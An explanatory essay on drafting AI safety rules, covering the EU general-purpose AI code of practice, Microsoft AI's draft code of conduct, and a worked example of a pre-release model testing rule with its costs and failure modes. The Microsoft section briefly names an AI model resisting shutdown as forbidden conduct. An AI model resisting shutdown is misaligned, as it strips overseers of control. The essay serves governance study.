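Rival companies are harder to bring together than members of one team. The European Union involved much of the AI industry in developing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the law classes as having "systemic risk".

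Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice* (2025). Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) describes a "multi-stakeholder process" in *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up to Code of Practice* (2025). On these accounts, the companies' role was closer to commenting on the code than drafting it, and they had no veto.

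The experts' code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, according to Jackson's *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025). Companies could sign at any time, but the European Commission asked existing providers, in its *General FAQ*, to sign before 1 August, the day before their duties under the AI Act began. That gave them three weeks with the final text instead of the three months the original timetable allowed, so even a company that had commented on every draft would have had to rush its legal review.

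It is harder to establish how the companies' comments changed the text. A clause may disappear between two drafts because a company disliked it or because the experts found it unworkable. A researcher can test whether the industry weakened the code by matching each change to the requests for it, then checking whether the new wording would still prevent the same conduct. Length is a poor guide because a shorter clause can be stricter.

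About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI is listed only for the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

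A signature is weak evidence that a company accepted the rules because it had a say in them. Signatories gain legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company with none of the most advanced models may also sign the safety chapter, which would require little of it. Signing does not prove compliance either. Mistral signed the whole code, but according to the AI Safety Index, it had not published a safety framework as of mid-2026.

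The two best-known refusals differ. xAI objected to the parts of the code that do not concern safety. Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code of practice* reports that the company said it "supports AI safety" but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright rules an "over-reach". That complaint does not show a gap between xAI endorsing safety and accepting safety rules.

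Meta refused the whole code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Both objections could be sound, and Meta could support them by naming the unclear clauses and the measures that the law does not require. Meta must also still comply with the AI Act and show that it does in some other way, so its refusal does not prove that it rejects the safeguards themselves.

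Because the code was divided into chapters, outsiders could see xAI's position on each. If it had been a single package, xAI might have refused all of it, and outsiders could not have told whether safety or copyright was the reason. A company that drafts a limit with its own team can likewise put the safety requirement in one document and contested matters, such as who pays for the testers, in another.

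### Microsoft AI's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets out how those models should behave, and opened it to comment for six weeks. Microsoft had worked on the code for five to six months, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. It had already consulted business leaders and experts in fields such as law and philosophy, and held focus groups with members of the public.

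Customers can adjust much of a model's behaviour under the code, but they cannot override certain limits. For example, Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that a model must not resist being shut down or help anyone build a biological weapon. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft also asked the public where the wording was "too loose to evaluate". That question is worth copying because it invites readers to point out rules so vague that nobody could break them.

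Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the code and planned to publish a revised version before using it in 2027, so comments could still change it. Readers can check whether they did by comparing the two versions, especially if the company explains which suggestions it rejected.

But public comment does little to show whether Microsoft's own staff accept the code. Unlike philosophers and focus groups, the teams that train the models might have to delay one that breaks it. The code also leaves open who in the company decides to shut a model down. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) raise this question in *Who Can Say No?*, though they agree that a model should never resist shutdown.

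### A procedure for drafting the rule

The head of safety at the invented company could follow seven steps to draft her next rule with the training team. Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole.

1. *Fix what is not negotiable.* She tells the team at the start that people outside it will run the tests and that a failed test stops the model. She keeps this list short. In the Norwegian shoe factory, a say in decisions that may have mattered little did not raise output.
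2. *Collect objections.* Members write them down separately before the first meeting, so that junior staff do not simply repeat what their manager thinks. They also mark which parts of the draft would be easy or hard for them.
3. *Revise.* She records every objection with her answer, including the reason for each one she rejects.
4. *Test the revision on past cases.* The company applies the new rule to models whose faults it already knows, and counts how many the rule would have caught.
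5. *Name an owner outside the team.* This person decides whether the revised rule is good enough and whether a model has passed.
6. *Set the override rule.* It specifies who can make an exception, on what grounds and for how long.
7. *Review after use.* The date and the figures for the review are part of the rule from the beginning.

She should also set a deadline for the talks. If the two sides have not agreed by then, she writes the rule herself, as a US agency can when negotiated rulemaking fails.

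The second step should include people a fault would harm, or someone who can speak for them. The training team knows the model best, but it may not share the public's priorities. Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which the general public was more inclined than AI practitioners to put safety and privacy first. Sales staff should also have a say if the rule could move dates they have promised to customers.

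A company with a works council, a body that represents employees to management, could ask it to collect the objections. Staff may be more candid with a representative they elected than with the head of safety. Deng and colleagues also mention a study of German practitioners in which the country's tradition of works councils had helped make ethical frameworks part of company life.

Rosenbacke and colleagues advise naming a person, not a committee, as the owner, so that someone can explain the decision afterwards. They want any challenge to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch. The written record should then show whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. Their paper bases this proposal on practices in other fields and does not test it in AI companies. But the proposal would fill the gap that the practitioners found in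 the fairness checklist, where nobody knew who could say "no-go".

An owner outside the team will know less about the model than its makers, but she can ask them for evidence and still decide for herself. An embedded evaluator could check her record, though Rosenbacke and colleagues note that with most developers, outsiders can warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

### The five-day test

Suppose the head of safety worries about models that staff use before release, which the three-week hold does not cover. She proposes that independent testers examine every new model version for five days before staff get broad access to it. The team makes 40 versions a year, so the rule would require 200 days of testing a year.

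The team objects that most versions are small corrections. It proposes testing only the eight largest steps, which would take 40 days. This is a good kind of objection because the team accepts some of the burden and makes a claim the company can check.

The company still has its last 40 versions and runs the full test on all of them. This takes 200 days of testers' time, but it delays nobody because the versions are old. Six fail, and five of those six are among the eight largest steps, so the team's rule would have caught those five.

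| Rule | Versions tested | Testing days | Failures caught, out of 6 | Days per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every version | 40 | 200 | 6 | 33 |
| Test eight at random | 8 | 40 | 1.2 on average | 33 |
| Test the eight largest steps | 8 | 40 | 5 | 8 |

The team was largely right, since its rule finds failures four times as efficiently as the original. Involving the team in writing the rule saved 160 days a year, but the team's rule missed one failure in six.

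Someone outside the team has to decide whether that is acceptable. If each day of testing costs the company $50,000, the full test costs $8 million more a year and catches one more failure. It is worth the money if such a failure would do more than $8 million of harm on average. The team would wait the extra 160 days, but customers or the public might bear most of the harm, so the team is badly placed to make this comparison for everyone.

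The owner should also ask how far she can trust the result, because six failures is a small sample. A rule that really caught only half of all failures would still catch at least five out of six about 11% of the time. The result would be even less reliable if the team had seen which versions failed before choosing its rule, because the team could then have picked a cut-off that happened to include five of them. The company should therefore settle the wording of the rule before anyone sees the test results.

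The rule needs a fixed threshold in any case, because nobody can know in March whether a version will be among the eight largest steps of the year. The threshold could be a certain amount of additional training, set so that eight of the past 40 versions would have exceeded it. It should count all training since the last *tested* version. Otherwise the team could split one large step into three small ones and test none of them.

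Next, the owner looks at the failure that the rule missed, a small update that gave the model a new tool, a web browser. Four of the 32 smaller versions had added a tool of some kind. If the rule also covers these four, it applies to 12 versions, takes 60 days and catches all six past failures. It saves 140 days instead of 160. The owner should not expect it to catch every future failure, since she added the second condition to fit a single case.

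She accepts this version provided the testers also examine one of the remaining small versions each quarter, chosen at random. That adds 20 days a year, for a total of 80. The random tests discourage the team from describing a risky version as minor, but they can take years to reveal a problem. Even if a fifth of the small versions were faulty, all four tests in a year would come back clean 41% of the time. After three years and 12 tests, that chance would be 7%.

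The override rule allows an exception only when a version fixes a fault that is already doing harm. The owner must sign the exception before staff get access, and the testers examine the version within ten days. The chief executive can overrule her, but only in writing.

After six months, the owner reviews how many versions the testers examined, what they found, how many exceptions she granted, and which faults turned up in untested versions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest also counting the decisions that changed after a challenge. They consider this more informative than the number of stops because it shows whether objections have any effect before a stop becomes necessary.

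The drafting takes time too. If the 12 team members each spend six hours on it, the total is 72 hours, or nine working days. That is little time to spend to save 120 testing days a year, but it would be a lot for a rule that affected only two versions.

### How joint drafting goes wrong

**The rule gets weaker with every draft.** Each concession can look minor compared with the previous draft, but if five rounds of talks each remove 15% of the rule's remaining coverage, about 44% of the original is left. The head of safety can detect this by testing every draft on the same 40 past versions and comparing the results with those of the first draft, not the latest one. A rule that takes less time to follow isn't necessarily weaker, since the team's proposal cut the time by 80% and missed only one failure that the original caught. A time-saving change is a warning sign when nobody has measured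 what it misses.

Changing a verb can also dilute a rule in a way that is easy to miss. If "the team must test" becomes "the team should consider testing", the rule still covers the same versions but is now optional. The fairness checklist used "consider" openly because it was meant to start conversations, but the same word removes the constraint from a rule meant to stop a model.

**The company consults after it has decided.** The signs are a signed contract with the testers, a launch date that leaves no room for changes, or a final text identical to the draft. An unchanged text could also mean that the draft was good, so the log of objections matters. The head of safety may have considered all 15 objections if she rejected each for a specific reason, but she probably did not if all 15 people got the same polite reply. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a similar failure, in which a company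 logs a real objection only after the decision, so the record can't show that the objection could have changed anything.

Asking the team whether it felt heard will not show whether its input could have changed the limit, since people can see a procedure as fairer even when they are heard too late to affect the decision.

**Exceptions become routine.** Suppose the owner grants one exception among the first 12 versions that the rule covers, three among the next 12 and seven among the 12 after that. The rule's text has not changed, but it was applied to only five of the latest 12 versions. The owner should look at the reasons for the seven exceptions. If most were real emergency repairs, the company needs a faster test for repairs. If most cite a launch date, managers have found a way around the rule, and she should refuse the next request.

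It helps to decide in advance how many exceptions will trigger an early review, for example two in a quarter. Without such a number, each exception will seem reasonable by itself.

**The test turns into paperwork.** Deng and colleagues report that practitioners feared this would happen to documentation of responsible AI work. The signs are that every version passes, the reports repeat the same sentences, and the testers finish on the afternoon of the fifth day whatever they are examining. A long run of passes might also mean that the models have improved, but a trial with known faults can show whether the testers are still looking properly.

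**The people who agreed to the rule leave.** If a third of the team changes each year, fewer than half of the original members are left after two years, and fewer than a third after three. The newcomers work under a rule that someone else negotiated, so they don't share any goodwill that came from taking part. They can at least learn from the log why the rule looks as it does. The regular review gives them a chance to object, provided the owner is willing to change the rule when one of them finds a version the rule should have caught.
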